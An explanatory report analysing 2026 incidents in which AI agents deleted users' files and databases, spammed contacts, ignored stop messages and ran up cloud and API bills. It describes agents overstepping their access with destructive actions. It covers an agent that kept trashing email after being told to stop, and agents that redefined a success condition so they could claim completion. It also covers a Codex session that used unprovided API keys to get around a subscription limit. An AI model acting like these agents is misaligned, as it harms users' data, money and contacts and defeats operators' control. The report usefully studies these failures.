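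Fable pointed out that an agent might still be using its files, and wrote a script to detect this and delay the deletion. Guillemot told it that the script seemed over-complicated. Fable then started an adversarial review that Guillemot hadn't asked for, in which a fresh copy of the model looked for faults in the design. The review twice triggered Anthropic's safety classifier, which can switch a session to another model if it flags the session as sensitive. The classifier switched this session from Fable to Opus 5 and then to Opus 4.8.

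Because deleting the contents of a link in /tmp could destroy data elsewhere, Opus 4.8 wrote a delete script that was supposed to work only inside /tmp. To prove that the script would refuse any other folder, it ran the script on Guillemot's home folder.

Accounts differ on what went wrong next. Guillemot writes that the safeguard didn't work. 凤凰网's *Claude安全机制大翻车，AI怒删开发者700GB主目录* (2026) reports that the script passed the test by identifying the home folder as off limits. It says the agent then began deleting the test's temporary files, but reused a variable that still held the home folder's address. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* also refers to a "variable collision". Anyone who wants to reuse the script needs to know whether the safeguard failed or the cleanup bypassed it. The session logs survived, so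 Guillemot should be able to settle the question.

In both versions, the agent used a real home folder when a dummy folder would have been enough. It could have created a folder with a few worthless files, set the script to treat that as the home folder, and then tried to delete it. The live test was safe only if the script already worked, which the agent was trying to find out.

Guillemot lost 700 GB, including about a week's work. The unwanted files in /tmp were among the few things the script did not delete. Many of the lost files were also on GitHub, and Codex pieced together many others from fragments in places such as session logs and extra copies of the code.

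Tom's Hardware suggests that the switch to an older model may have contributed, and 凤凰网 argues more strongly that weaker models make more mistakes with variables and paths. That is possible, but nobody has published a comparison in which Fable finished the same task. Fable also started the unrequested review, and Opus 4.8 noticed the problem with links.

### Repairs that made things worse

In another group of cases, the agent deleted data while trying to fix an earlier problem. In August 2026, a Reddit user asked Claude Opus 5 to back up a Windows computer. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent seems to have concluded that it had put the backup in the wrong place. It then deleted the supposed backup, which was actually the user's profile folder, where Windows keeps a person's documents and settings.

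The agent mistook the user's profile folder for a temporary backup, apparently because the path was written in an unfamiliar form. It was using a Unix-style command shell on Windows, which writes C:\Users\ as /c/Users/. The agent ran `rm -rf` on the folder and afterwards replied, "Sorry, typo." The user wrote that the agent had wiped the "entire drive", but the command covered only the profile.

The command `cygpath -w`, which comes with many Unix-style programs for Windows, converts a file path into its Windows form. It would have shown that the supposed backup was the folder the agent was meant to protect. Looking inside the folder might not have revealed this, since a backup of a profile contains the same files as the profile.

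A database deletion in April 2026 also began as an attempted repair. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, was using Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Cursor is another company's product and Anthropic supplied only the model, although Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, says that Anthropic operates Cursor. During a routine task, the agent found that its login details were not the ones the system expected. It responded by deleting the volume (the online equivalent of a disk) that held the company's customer database, which took nine seconds.

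Rental companies lost access to customer records and bookings during the 30-hour outage. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, said at one point that three months of reservations were gone, but the company recovered its data two days later.

The agent's motive is less certain than the deletion, because it comes from a confession that Crane asked the agent to write. The agent wrote that it had wanted to "fix" the mismatch and that "you never asked me to delete anything". It also listed the safety rules it had broken, including one against destructive actions without explicit permission. The agent could still delete the volume, which suggests that this rule was only text in its instructions and that no approval gate enforced it.

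The agent's attempt to fix the access problem did far more damage than the problem itself. If the agent had stopped at the access problem, someone would have had to correct the credentials, but the database would have been unharmed.

Saw_Moe describes a similar but smaller escalation in *Claude deleted my one week work!*, an undated post on Google's developer forum. The post quotes Claude, running in Antigravity, as admitting that it had tried to delete one conflicting folder and had removed the entire web application around it. The deletion command had been running for more than 16 minutes.

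Repairs call for particular caution because an unexpected error is often a sign that the agent has misunderstood the machine. Opus 5 had evidently lost track of where the backup was, and then used the same mistaken belief to decide what to delete. An agent in that position has good reason to check again before changing anything and to leave the extra copy in place, since a misplaced backup does little harm beyond taking up disk space.

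### More access than the task required

These false beliefs led to so much destruction only because the agents had permission to delete the files and databases. In the main cases from 2026, the agents had far more access than their work required.

| Case | What the task required | What the agent could also delete |
|---|---|---|
| Craig's project | Replacing the mirror | The live project and its Git history |
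| Guillemot's computer | Managing files in /tmp | The whole home folder |
| The Windows backup | Reading the profile and writing a copy elsewhere | The profile itself |
| William Baude's documents | Changing page numbers | A syllabus and a year of lecture notes |
| PocketOS | A routine coding task | The live customer database |

The cause of Baude's loss is the hardest to determine. Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber pages, and it deleted the current syllabus and a year of notes for a course on constitutional law. In an apology quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, the agent blamed "my own carelessness" but identified no command. The agent may have made new versions of the documents and then deleted the wrong ones, but this is a guess. Baude recovered the files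 through Dropbox, an online storage service that keeps deleted files for a time.

An agent without restrictions can access everything its operator can. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a student describes asking Codex to delete unnecessary files from a project folder. Codex instead began deleting the whole C: drive. The student noticed only when "permission denied" errors appeared, after Codex had deleted about 700 GB.

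Codex runs by default in a sandbox that limits which files it can change, but users can turn on a full access mode without it. Vaughan (2026), in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, writes that every reported deletion by GPT-5.6 occurred in full access mode, and none occurred with the sandbox or approval gates in place. Sottiaux said more cautiously that the deletions "most commonly" occurred when users had turned on full access mode and left off auto review, a feature that checks for high-risk actions and rejects them. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* changes this to "almost always". The link to full access mode makes sense, because a sandbox that only allows changes in the project folder and /tmp would block the deletion of a home folder, whatever the value of HOME.

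The explanation about HOME does not fit every GPT-5.6 case. The developer Bruno Lemos lost a production database, the live one that an application's users depend on. In a post that it-daily quotes, Lemos wrote that this had never happened with any other model. According to Vaughan, the agent had decided by itself to run "destructive integration tests". Such tests check whether the parts of a program work together, and they often begin by emptying the database, which is normal with a test database. The agent could run them on the live database because it had access to it, but a mistake about HOME would not explain why it did.

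A sandbox may not protect the project itself, since the agent needs to change files there. OpenAI says Codex's default sandbox keeps .git read-only even inside a folder the agent can edit. A similar rule could have preserved Craig's Git history and any files saved in it. Claude Code also has a sandbox, but Antipov points out that on Windows it requires WSL2, an add-on that runs Linux inside Windows.

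The operators chose or at least accepted this access, but the deletions weren't entirely their fault. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* quotes Sottiaux as saying that OpenAI did not want the system to behave this way, even in full access mode without the safeguards. Shumer and Lemos also hadn't asked for the deletions, even though their agents had permission to delete anything.

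### Whether these are ordinary human mistakes

Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT 5.3 Codex erases entire hard drive thanks to tiny error* calls the stray backslash that emptied the F: drive a typo that could have happened to anyone. That seems right. Experienced programmers also misplace backslashes, trust variables they haven't checked, forget about links and destroy data during repairs. In 2017, an engineer at the software company GitLab trying to fix a faulty database copy deleted about 300 GB of live data by running the command on the wrong server.

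In other cases, a person seems less likely to have made the same mistake. Someone who used the Windows computer every day would be unlikely to mistake their own profile for a stray backup. A programmer might well test a delete script on the wrong folder, but would probably hesitate to choose the one with all their work in it. People know which files matter to them without looking it up, while an agent has only what is in its context window, where the path to a home folder can look like any other path.

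The comparison with human error also leaves out the decisions that came before the destructive command. Guillemot hadn't asked for a review, Lemos hadn't asked for destructive tests and Crane hadn't asked for any deletion. A human assistant who did these things unasked would have made an error of judgement as well as a slip. Sottiaux's description of the HOME deletions as an "honest mistake" is therefore fair for the last step, but it doesn't explain why a cleanup or a test included that step.

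An agent can write a script and run it before anyone has read it. This difference matters more than speed, which is less important than the headlines suggest. `rm -rf` runs equally fast whoever starts it, and a person could also have deleted Craig's files in 103 seconds. A slow deletion is no safer if nobody is watching, as Saw_Moe's 16-minute deletion shows.

Nobody has published the figures needed to compare how often agents and people make these mistakes. Sottiaux said the GPT-5.6 deletions happened "extremely rarely" but gave no rate.

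A model can repeat the same mistake on the computer of anyone who runs it, so its bad habits can affect more machines than a single programmer's. Several GPT-5.6 users reported unexpected deletions within days of one another, and OpenAI traced most of those it investigated to the same mistake with HOME. A developer can also fix such a mistake for many users at once. According to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), OpenAI updated Codex in August so that it verifies the target of a deletion command before running it.

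## How agents deleted and sent messages without permission

When an agent deletes files, the damage can often be traced to one command. Disputes over email and chat accounts are more often about whether the agent had permission. The operator may have given or refused it in a single message hours earlier, and that message may no longer be in the agent's context window.

### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, works on making AI systems do what people intend. In early 2026 she had an OpenClaw agent sort a low-stakes test inbox, which she called her toy inbox. After this had gone well for weeks, she connected the agent to her much larger real inbox. She asked it to suggest what it would archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to", as Willison (2026) quotes from her posts of 23 February.

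The agent started clearing the inbox anyway, and Yue noticed on her phone. Willison includes a description of her screenshot, which shows the agent's commands between her messages. One command carried the comment "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", with an exception for emails on a list to keep. At 6:00 PM Yue asked what the agent was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent and stopped the deletions by killing all the processes on it.

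TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports the loss of more than 200 emails. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quotes an apology in which the agent wrote that it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds".

Those emails were probably recoverable. Gmail normally keeps deleted messages in Trash for 30 days, and a Notion guide explains how to move them back. Archiving a message removes it from the inbox but not from the account. None of the commands Willison describes empties the Trash, though the screenshot may not show the whole run. The press reports don't say whether Yue restored her emails. If she did, this was a near miss. The AI Incident Database writes only that the agent "tried to delete" emails, possibly because they could have left the inbox without leaving the account.

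### How a summary can lose a rule

Yue says that her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, which replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary, and that her instruction was lost in the process. An example with invented but realistic numbers shows how this can happen.

Suppose the context window holds 200,000 tokens and the framework starts compaction at 180,000. The framework's base instructions and tool descriptions take up 20,000 tokens. The operator's rule, "suggest what to delete but wait for my approval", takes 30 tokens with a little explanation. The inbox holds 400 emails of 500 tokens each, or 200,000 tokens, so the emails can't all fit alongside the instructions.

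1. The operator writes the rule and the agent starts reading.
2. After 320 emails, the context holds 180,030 tokens and compaction begins.
3. The framework keeps the latest 40 emails word for word. It sends the rule and the first 280 emails, 140,030 tokens in all, to a model that writes a summary of 2,000 tokens.
4. The summary describes the task as sorting the inbox, and lists which senders to keep and which kinds of email to remove. It omits the rule.
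5. The agent continues with 42,000 tokens of context and reads the last 80 emails. It now has a list of emails to remove and no instruction to wait.

The summary is a seventieth as long as the text it replaces. If everything shrank in proportion, the 30-token rule would get less than half a token. The rule survives only if the summarizing model treats it as more important than any of the emails. A good model often will, but operators can't count on it. The Daily Star mentions complaints on GitHub from OpenClaw users who had lost days of context to compaction without notice.

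If the toy inbox was small, it couldn't have exposed this problem. With 40 emails, the context in this example would reach about 40,000 tokens, far below the threshold. However long the test ran, success would show only that the agent waited while the rule was in its context. One trial with several hundred unimportant emails would have been a better test.

The rule would have survived compaction if the operator had written it in AGENTS.md, but only an approval gate could have stopped the model from breaking it.

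### Why the stop messages failed

The model may not have received Yue's messages while it was deleting, although many reports said that the agent ignored her. The framework controls when a chat message reaches the model. According to *Streaming and queue mode*, a third-party guide from March 2026, OpenClaw's default mode at the time, "collect", held new messages until the agent finished its current turn. A single turn can include a long series of deletions, so if Yue was using the default, her messages were waiting in a queue.

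OpenClaw also had a way to bypass the queue. The framework compares each incoming message with a list of stop phrases and, if the whole message matches one, cancels the run without involving the model. Yue's wording was evidently not on the list. Version 2026.2.24, released within about two days of her posts, added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", according to its release notes. The current list, in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, also includes "stop don't do anything", so it now covers all three of her attempts. The release notes don't mention Yue, but the changes were very likely a response to her posts.

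The February release expanded a list that already existed, so "stop" by itself would probably have worked that evening. The list still does not include "Stop deleting my emails".

OpenClaw's *Command queue* now lists the default as "steer", which passes a new message to the model during the turn, but only after the tool calls already running have finished. If one command moves 200 emails to the Trash at one per second and the operator objects after ten seconds, the model reads the objection only after all 200 have been moved. Steer is still an improvement on collect because the objection can prevent the next command.

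| What the operator does | What has to happen before the agent stops | What can keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Sends an ordinary message in collect mode | The turn has to end | All the remaining tool calls in the turn |
| Sends an ordinary message in steer mode | The running tool calls have to finish, and the model has to decide to stop | The current command, or a whole batch launched together |
| Sends a recognized stop phrase | The framework has to cancel the run | Commands the agent started in the background |
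| Ends every process on the computer | The operating system has to close the programs | Nothing on that computer |

OpenClaw's developers warn in *Steering queue* that asking an agent in ordinary language to stop doesn't confirm that the work has stopped. A proper stop command reports what happened.

Ending the process stops the agent because it removes the program that turns the model's text into actions. The model provider's servers may still finish generating the next tool call, but no program is left to carry it out. Yue was also right to kill everything on the machine, since a background command can keep running after the agent run that started it has ended.

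### Whether the agent remembered the rule

Afterwards, Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her telling it not to act until she approved. It answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This seems to contradict her explanation, because the agent shouldn't have been able to remember the rule if compaction had erased it.

But her question restated the rule, so the rule was in the model's context when it answered, even if it had been lost earlier. The model was about as likely to agree with her account either way, so its answer can't show whether it had lost the instruction.

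The apology contains one detail that was not in the question. The agent admitted acting without "showing you the plan first", which resembles Yue's original request for suggestions. It might have found that request in a saved transcript or a memory file, or it might have added the phrase because it is an obvious one to use when apologizing for acting without approval.

The published evidence consists of Yue's posts and screenshots of the chat, which don't include the compaction summary. The saved session would be much better evidence. Yue's explanation is very likely right if the rule is missing from both the summary and the messages kept alongside it, and the deletions started after compaction. If the summary contains the rule, the model broke an instruction it still had. If the deletions started before compaction, compaction didn't cause them.

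When someone on X suggested that other instructions had told the agent to be proactive, Yue replied that she had already deleted all such lines she could find. She might have missed one, she wrote, and "that's the part I haven't figured out yet", according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Losing the rule would explain why the agent no longer had an instruction to wait, but not why it went from suggesting deletions to carrying them out. A leftover line about taking the initiative would help to explain that, as would a summary that described the job as cleaning up the inbox.

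Compaction still seems the most likely cause, because the agent had behaved well for weeks and the main known change was the size of the inbox. The agent also told Yue that it had saved the approval rule to its memory and that "It won't happen again". Of the two, only the saved rule may help, if the framework loads it in later sessions.

### How far each party was at fault

Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and said she had become overconfident. The clearest mistake was giving the agent much more access than its task required, as also happened in many of the file deletions. The agent only needed to read email to suggest deletions, but it could also move email to the Trash.

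The developers of OpenClaw bear more responsibility for what happened after the deletions began, because an operator can reasonably expect the agent to stop when told "STOP OPENCLAW". Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, had told Bloomberg earlier that month that the main security breaches came from users who hadn't read the guidelines, and that the project was for "tech savvy people that know what they are doing" (quoted in The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026)). That defence is weak here, because Yue is about as well qualified as an OpenClaw user can be.

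The model's share of the responsibility is the hardest to judge. The AI Incident Database lists Steinberger among the developers and Yue among those who deployed the system, but it doesn't name a model. Yet a model proposed the "nuclear option" of trashing nearly everything more than about a week old. Even without the rule, that is a drastic way to tidy someone's inbox, and a careful human assistant would have asked first. How far the model was at fault depends on what instructions the summary contained.

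Based on the published evidence, the framework was mostly responsible for the size of the loss, because a working stop command would have ended the run at 6:01. Assigning responsibility for the first deletion would require the transcript.

### Hundreds of iMessages

Agents can also send messages that their users never wanted, and these are harder to undo because other people have already received them. Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, began using OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. At first it sent him a news digest every morning. Then he gave it access to iMessage. According to Bloomberg's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026), it sent Boyd and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed random contacts.

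The Daily Star later described this as more than 500 messages to random contacts. In the original report, most of the messages went to the couple, with no figure given for anyone else. Boyd concluded that the software "wasn't buggy. It was dangerous", and patched his own copy.

The Bloomberg article doesn't give a technical cause. One possibility is an echo loop. When an agent uses its operator's own iMessage account, its replies appear among the operator's other messages. If the framework treats one of these replies as a new incoming message, the model answers it, and that answer triggers another reply. At one message every ten seconds, such a loop would produce 500 messages in under an hour and a half.

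OpenClaw version 2026.2.24 strengthened protection against iMessage echoes and stopped heartbeats, the agent's periodic wake-ups, from spamming direct chats. The echo fix makes it plausible that a fault of this kind caused Boyd's flood of messages, but OpenClaw doesn't connect the fix with Boyd. Heartbeats are a poor explanation because, at the default interval of 30 minutes and one message each, 500 messages would take more than ten days, and Bloomberg published the story on 4 February.

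Some messages may have been sent without the model deciding to contact anyone. In Boxmining's *OpenClaw WhatsApp messaging fix*, an operator describes waking up to find that an agent had messaged his girlfriend overnight. He had moved it from WhatsApp to Discord and thought he had disconnected the old account, but the agent tried to reconnect. After that, each message from his girlfriend triggered a pairing request, an automatic reply that tells unknown senders to get the operator's approval. OpenClaw can send that reply without calling the model. The same feature might explain some of the messages to Boyd's "random contacts" if they had texted him first.

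Anyone investigating an unwanted message should check whether the model requested it through a tool call or the framework generated it, because changing the agent's instructions won't fix a fault in the framework.

Anthropic's commercial assistant, Claude, can now also write and send emails without asking each time if the user allows it, according to Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox*.

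### Jack Luo's dating profile

Jack Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student in California, found that his OpenClaw agent had signed him up for online dating. The site, MoltMatch, lets agents look for partners on behalf of their operators. The agent had written a profile of him and was screening potential dates, but had not found him a match. Luo was looking for love, but he told the news agency AFP that the profile "doesn't really show who I actually am, authentically".

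The Star's *Hot bots* (2026), which carries AFP's report, also reports that Luo, by his account, wanted to explore what the agent could do and told it to join Moltbook, the forum for AI agents, "and other platforms" (AFP's paraphrase). MoltMatch is arguably another platform. Unlike Yue's agent, which was explicitly told to wait, Luo's seems to have followed a vague instruction further than he expected.

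The dating profile was still unacceptable, because it made public claims about its operator's personality and intentions, whereas joining a forum as an agent mostly reveals something about the agent. A sensible assistant would have noticed the difference and asked first. David Krueger, an assistant professor at the University of Montreal, told AFP that it can be hard to tell whether an agent misbehaved because of its design or because the user told it to. The exact wording of Luo's instruction would help a great deal here, but AFP only paraphrases it.

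It is also unclear how much the agent did itself. Andy Chun, a professor at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, told AFP that agents on the platform can only swipe, match, message and tip. If so, the agent may have registered Luo and supplied some text, and the site may have built the profile from that.

Another profile, "June Wu", used photographs of June Chong, a freelance model in Malaysia, without her consent. It had nine matches and was the third "most wanted" on one version of the site. Chong had no AI agent and didn't use dating apps. Chun thought a person had probably linked an agent to a fake X account with Chong's photographs, so this looks more like human impersonation than an agent acting without permission.

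### Thank-you emails from the AI Village

In December 2025, agents in the AI Village sent hundreds of unsolicited emails to developers and educators. The nonprofit Sage runs the AI Village. It gives models from several companies their own computers and email accounts and lets them work towards a shared goal in public. Although Sage isn't a private user, it acted as the agents' operator by choosing their goal, their access and how closely to supervise them.

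AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) reproduces the instructions given to the ten agents for 22 to 26 December. They were to do as many random acts of kindness as possible for a variety of people, and an act counted only if they got confirmation that the recipient appreciated it.

The agents soon settled on thank-you emails. On the first day Claude Haiku sent 24 and Claude Opus sent 11. By the end of Christmas Eve the agents had counted 118 "verified" acts, but they had mostly verified that the emails were sent, by looking for Gmail's "Message sent" notice and checking the Sent folder. AI Digest mentions only one confirmed positive response, from a woman with a chair caning business. The agents had replaced the condition they were given, that someone appreciated the act, with one they could meet on their own. Nothing published suggests that compaction caused this.

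One of the emails went to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (2025), Willison reconstructed the incident from data that the project's website loads. Claude Opus 4.5 found Pike's address by adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub, which reveals the author's email. According to the log, the agent sent the email about six minutes after finding the address, on Christmas Day. It then recorded "Act #3 COMPLETE" and began looking for a fourth recipient. Pike responded with a furious public post.

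The logs also help correct AI Digest's narrative, which was written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and carries a warning about inaccuracies. The narrative says that Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, complained with the one-word reply "Stop" at 18:10 on Christmas Day. In the log that Willison recovered, the time of the email to van Rossum converts to 18:28 UTC. If the narrative also uses UTC, it places the complaint 18 minutes before the email was sent.

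Sage already had a warning from its own project. In November it reported that Claude agents had sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists within two weeks. Most contained factual errors, and the agents had invented most of the addresses. Willison argues that nobody should let agents email strangers without human review, and that the errors weren't the main problem. He also objects to signing the emails "Claude Opus 4.5", because some people blamed Anthropic, which had no part in running the experiment.

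Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, thought the emails had wasted little of people's time but agreed that Sage should probably have acted sooner. Sage added a rule to the agents' prompt against sending unsolicited email and also sent them the rule in a message. The agents stopped their campaigns. They then built a web form where people could ask for help, asked Binksmith to approve it and spent the afternoon checking for a reply, but received none.

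Willison at first thought that Sage should have cut off the email accounts instead. He then realized that agents with unrestricted computers could register for free webmail, so Sage would still need a written rule. Putting the rule in the prompt also made it less likely to disappear than Yue's instruction, which she had given once in a chat.

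## How agents ran up bills

Agents can cost their operators a lot of money without deleting or sending anything. Almost every step involves a paid call to a model, and some agents can also rent computers or make payments. In the reported cases, some agents repeated steps without making progress, and others carried out plans far larger than the task required. One agent ran up charges through paid accounts that its operator had not offered it.

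### Repeated steps in AutoGPT

Private users first ran up bills with an agent in spring 2023, using AutoGPT. It was expensive to run because it called GPT-4 at every step. Jina AI's *Auto-GPT Unmasked* calculates that, at GPT-4's original prices, a step that filled the 8,000-token context window with 6,400 tokens of input and 1,600 of output cost 28.8 cents. A small task often took 50 steps, which comes to $14.40 at that rate.

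Users paid as much for a step that achieved nothing as for a useful one. Analytics India Magazine quotes a Reddit user who watched AutoGPT "get stuck in a loop and make me literally pay for it". According to the magazine, AutoGPT also didn't learn from earlier tasks, so a request for a slightly different recipe restarted the whole process. At two steps a minute, a stuck agent would have cost about $35 an hour. The small context window kept the price of each step roughly constant.

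### Why long runs cost more than people expect

Context windows have since grown to as much as a million tokens. Because the framework resends the whole context at every step, a late step in a long run can cost far more than an early one.

Suppose the context starts at c tokens and each step adds k tokens of tool requests and results. The first step sends c tokens, the second sends c + k, and step n sends c + (n − 1)k. Over n steps, the agent sends

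nc + kn(n − 1)/2 input tokens.

The first term is the opening text, sent n times. The second term covers everything the agent adds along the way, and it grows with the square of the number of steps. With c = 5,000, k = 1,000 and n = 100, the total is 5.45 million tokens. The last call contains only 104,000 tokens, so a cost estimate based on the length of the finished conversation would be too low by a factor of 52.

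According to *My codex session hit its subscription limit* (dev112, 2026), a user's July 2026 bill from OpenAI was about $453 for 56.3 million input tokens and 5.9 million output tokens. Output tokens usually cost several times as much as input tokens. If they cost five to eight times as much here, and OpenAI charged full price for all the input, a million input tokens cost between $4.40 and $5.30. At $5 per million, the input for the 100-step run costs about $27.

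Caching makes this much cheaper. The provider stores the results of processing text it has already received and charges less when the next call begins with the same text. In the example, only 104,000 of the 5.45 million tokens are new, and the other 98% can come from the cache. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price.

| Steps | Input tokens sent | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
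|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.475 million | $7.38 | $0.98 |
| 100 | 5.45 million | $27.25 | $3.19 |
| 200 | 20.9 million | $104.50 | $11.37 |

In *Unexpected Codex 5h Quota Exhaustion on Pro 5X*, a user of OpenAI's forum describes a background memory job that read 168.2 million input tokens, 167.4 million of them from the cache. The job used up the user's five-hour allowance even though it didn't appear as a normal conversation in Codex.

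Even with caching, doubling the steps from 100 to 200 multiplies the cost by about 3.6. The discount depends on the beginning of the text staying the same, and providers keep the cache only for a limited time, so a compaction or a long pause can make the next call more expensive. But compaction also stops the context from growing, so an endless loop eventually costs a fairly steady amount per hour.

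Some pricing rules make costs jump at a threshold. *The 272K Tripwire* (2026) explains that OpenAI charged a higher rate for the whole of any GPT-5.6 request above 272,000 tokens, not just the excess. The run in the example would reach that threshold at step 268. An update on 18 July 2026 made Codex compact the conversation by default before that point, but Codex still gave no warning when a session came close.

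Sub-agents multiply the cost because each has its own context. They may also start with a large one. According to *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, another forum thread, a Codex sub-agent inherits most of its parent's conversation by default. A sub-agent that starts with 50,000 tokens instead of 5,000 sends 9.95 million tokens over its first 100 steps instead of 5.45 million. In November 2026, rulestack reported in *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens* that a single prompt had kept Claude Code running for 23 hours. About two thirds of the tokens went to 22 long-lived sub-agents.

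Most coding tasks cost far less than this. In *How 20 Vercel AI SDK tickets drove the agent cost gap*, Dolezal (2026) gave the same 49 programming tasks to Claude Code and Codex and estimated total costs of $44.00 and $27.29, or about 90 and 56 cents per task. An operator who has watched dozens of ordinary runs may therefore not know how much an exceptional one can cost.

### Loops that look like waiting

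Since 2023, agents stuck in endless loops have often been checking whether something has finished. Relux Works' *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day* describes this problem in Codex's goal mode, in which the agent works until it meets a stated goal. The software restarted the model 0.03 seconds after each turn, and the model reread a context of hundreds of thousands of tokens at every check. In an archive of 3,808 sessions, the 52 that used goal mode accounted for half of all input tokens.

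With a context of 200,000 tokens and a cached price of 50 cents per million tokens, each check costs 10 cents. An agent that did nothing but wait for eight hours, checking once a minute, would cost $48. On a subscription, the checks use up the user's allowance instead.

Sometimes the client software may be stuck rather than the model. In *GPT-5.6*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user describes about 25,000 calls that were meant to produce images but produced none. One session started 76 times in 29.3 hours, and several sessions compacted their context 13 or 14 times within a minute. The user concluded that the client software had failed to hold a stable context and kept retrying. If so, better instructions to the model wouldn't have helped.

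This user first described about 9.31 billion tokens of context traffic as "billed tokens" but later withdrew that description as wrong. Token counts can't be converted into dollars without knowing how many tokens were cached and at what price.

The most expensive loop with a named source happened at a company, not to a private user, so it is included only for comparison. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes the case, which comes from a Google Cloud and Mandiant report. An accounting agent came across a corrupted record, the tool for formatting it failed, and the agent kept trying to correct it. The agent made more than 15,000 calls in under an hour, at an average of about $3.30 each. A similar story about a $47,000 loop circulates widely, but it remains unconfirmed without a bill or log to support it.

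### Five large servers for a hobbyist network

In May 2026 an agent spent its operator's money on an oversized plan to scan DN42, a private network on which volunteers practise the techniques used to run the internet's backbone. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) gives a first-hand account from the network members' side.

On 9 May the agent, posting as JertLinc3522, asked DN42's administrators to register it so it could index the network. It said its operator had set a deadline for the following week, when its key for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud rental business, would expire. Scanning DN42 is not unusual. According to *AI agent bankrupted their operator while trying to scan DN42* (2026), a bilingual copy of Lan Tian's post, members usually announce a scan on the mailing list, let others opt out and keep to a reasonable speed.

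The operator had given the agent full access to AWS. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) reports that the agent rented five servers with 48 virtual processors each, along with load balancers and other services. It then applied its setup template repeatedly, duplicating the whole arrangement. DN42 members estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

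More powerful servers couldn't have made it possible to scan the whole address block, fd00::/8, which contains 2^120 addresses. At 100 gigabits per second and 64 bytes per probe, the servers could try about 195 million addresses a second. A single subnet of 2^64 addresses would take them about 3,000 years, and the block contains 2^56 such subnets. The agent needed to find out which addresses were in use, and DN42's registry would have been a good place to start.

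The agent seems to have understood that the servers were costing money. *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026) quotes it telling the members that its servers were "standing by, consuming credits with each passing hour". It used this to urge them to hurry, although it could have switched the servers off.

Some members deliberately added to the bill. Lan Tian writes, in a passage the same blog quotes, that they reached a silent consensus to waste the agent's tokens and AWS resources. How much this added is unclear.

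The run ended after about 24 hours, when the operator noticed the charges on their card and stopped the agent. AWS billing data can lag by up to a day, so a budget alert might not have come sooner. The operator told DN42 that the next agent would get "only a restricted aws key" and a limit on its scanning speed.

According to the operator, the bill was $6,531.30, which AWS later reduced to $1,894. The original bill works out at about $54 an hour for each of the five servers. Servers of this size normally cost far less, so the duplicates, the other services and data traffic probably made up most of it. The original figure appeared in an email asking DN42 members for cryptocurrency donations, and one member had suspected a scam from the agent's first message. The agent's behaviour is better documented than the bill because it happened in public.

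### Paid keys in the project folder

The Codex user dev112 lost less money, but the agent's conduct is more troubling because dev112 had never meant it to use an account billed by usage. In July 2026 dev112 split a large image and video analysis job among ten Codex sessions running on a ChatGPT subscription, which covers a limited amount of use for a fixed fee. Each session had instructions to keep working until its batch was complete. The instructions prohibited the ChatGPT website but didn't mention OpenAI's API, which is billed by the token.

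The working folder contained a settings file called .env, where dev112's application kept its keys for OpenAI and Google's Gemini. One session wrote programs that read those keys and sent the work directly to both companies' APIs. On 19 July these programs made 1,917 requests to OpenAI, which cost about $453.

OpenAI automatically charged dev112's card three times to top up the account's balance, for $114.99, $110.74 and $103.52. These charges, $329.25 in total, paid for part of the $453 of usage. Google also charged for its share, but dev112 couldn't work out how much because the application used the same Gemini key.

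Separate Python programs had made these calls, so Codex's request log recorded none of them. dev112 found the charges on the billing dashboard. The July bill came to $812.47, despite the $600 spending limit on the organisation's account. Automatic top-ups can also let a runaway agent keep spending. *The token wallet that refilled itself* (Churchill, 2026) describes a chief executive whose agent spent $1,000 over a weekend from a balance that refilled automatically from the card.

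According to dev112, the session reached its subscription limit and then wrote the programs to get around it, but the line numbers dev112 cites from the saved transcript suggest a different order. The first program's design is in lines 1 to 17, the agent mentions pending API responses around line 1,100, and the message about the limit is at the end, around line 4,434. A session that has used up its allowance also can't normally call the model to write anything. The agent may have hit an earlier limit that the transcript doesn't include. Otherwise, it chose the paid route before anything had blocked it, using whatever keys were available. The full transcript with timestamps would settle this.

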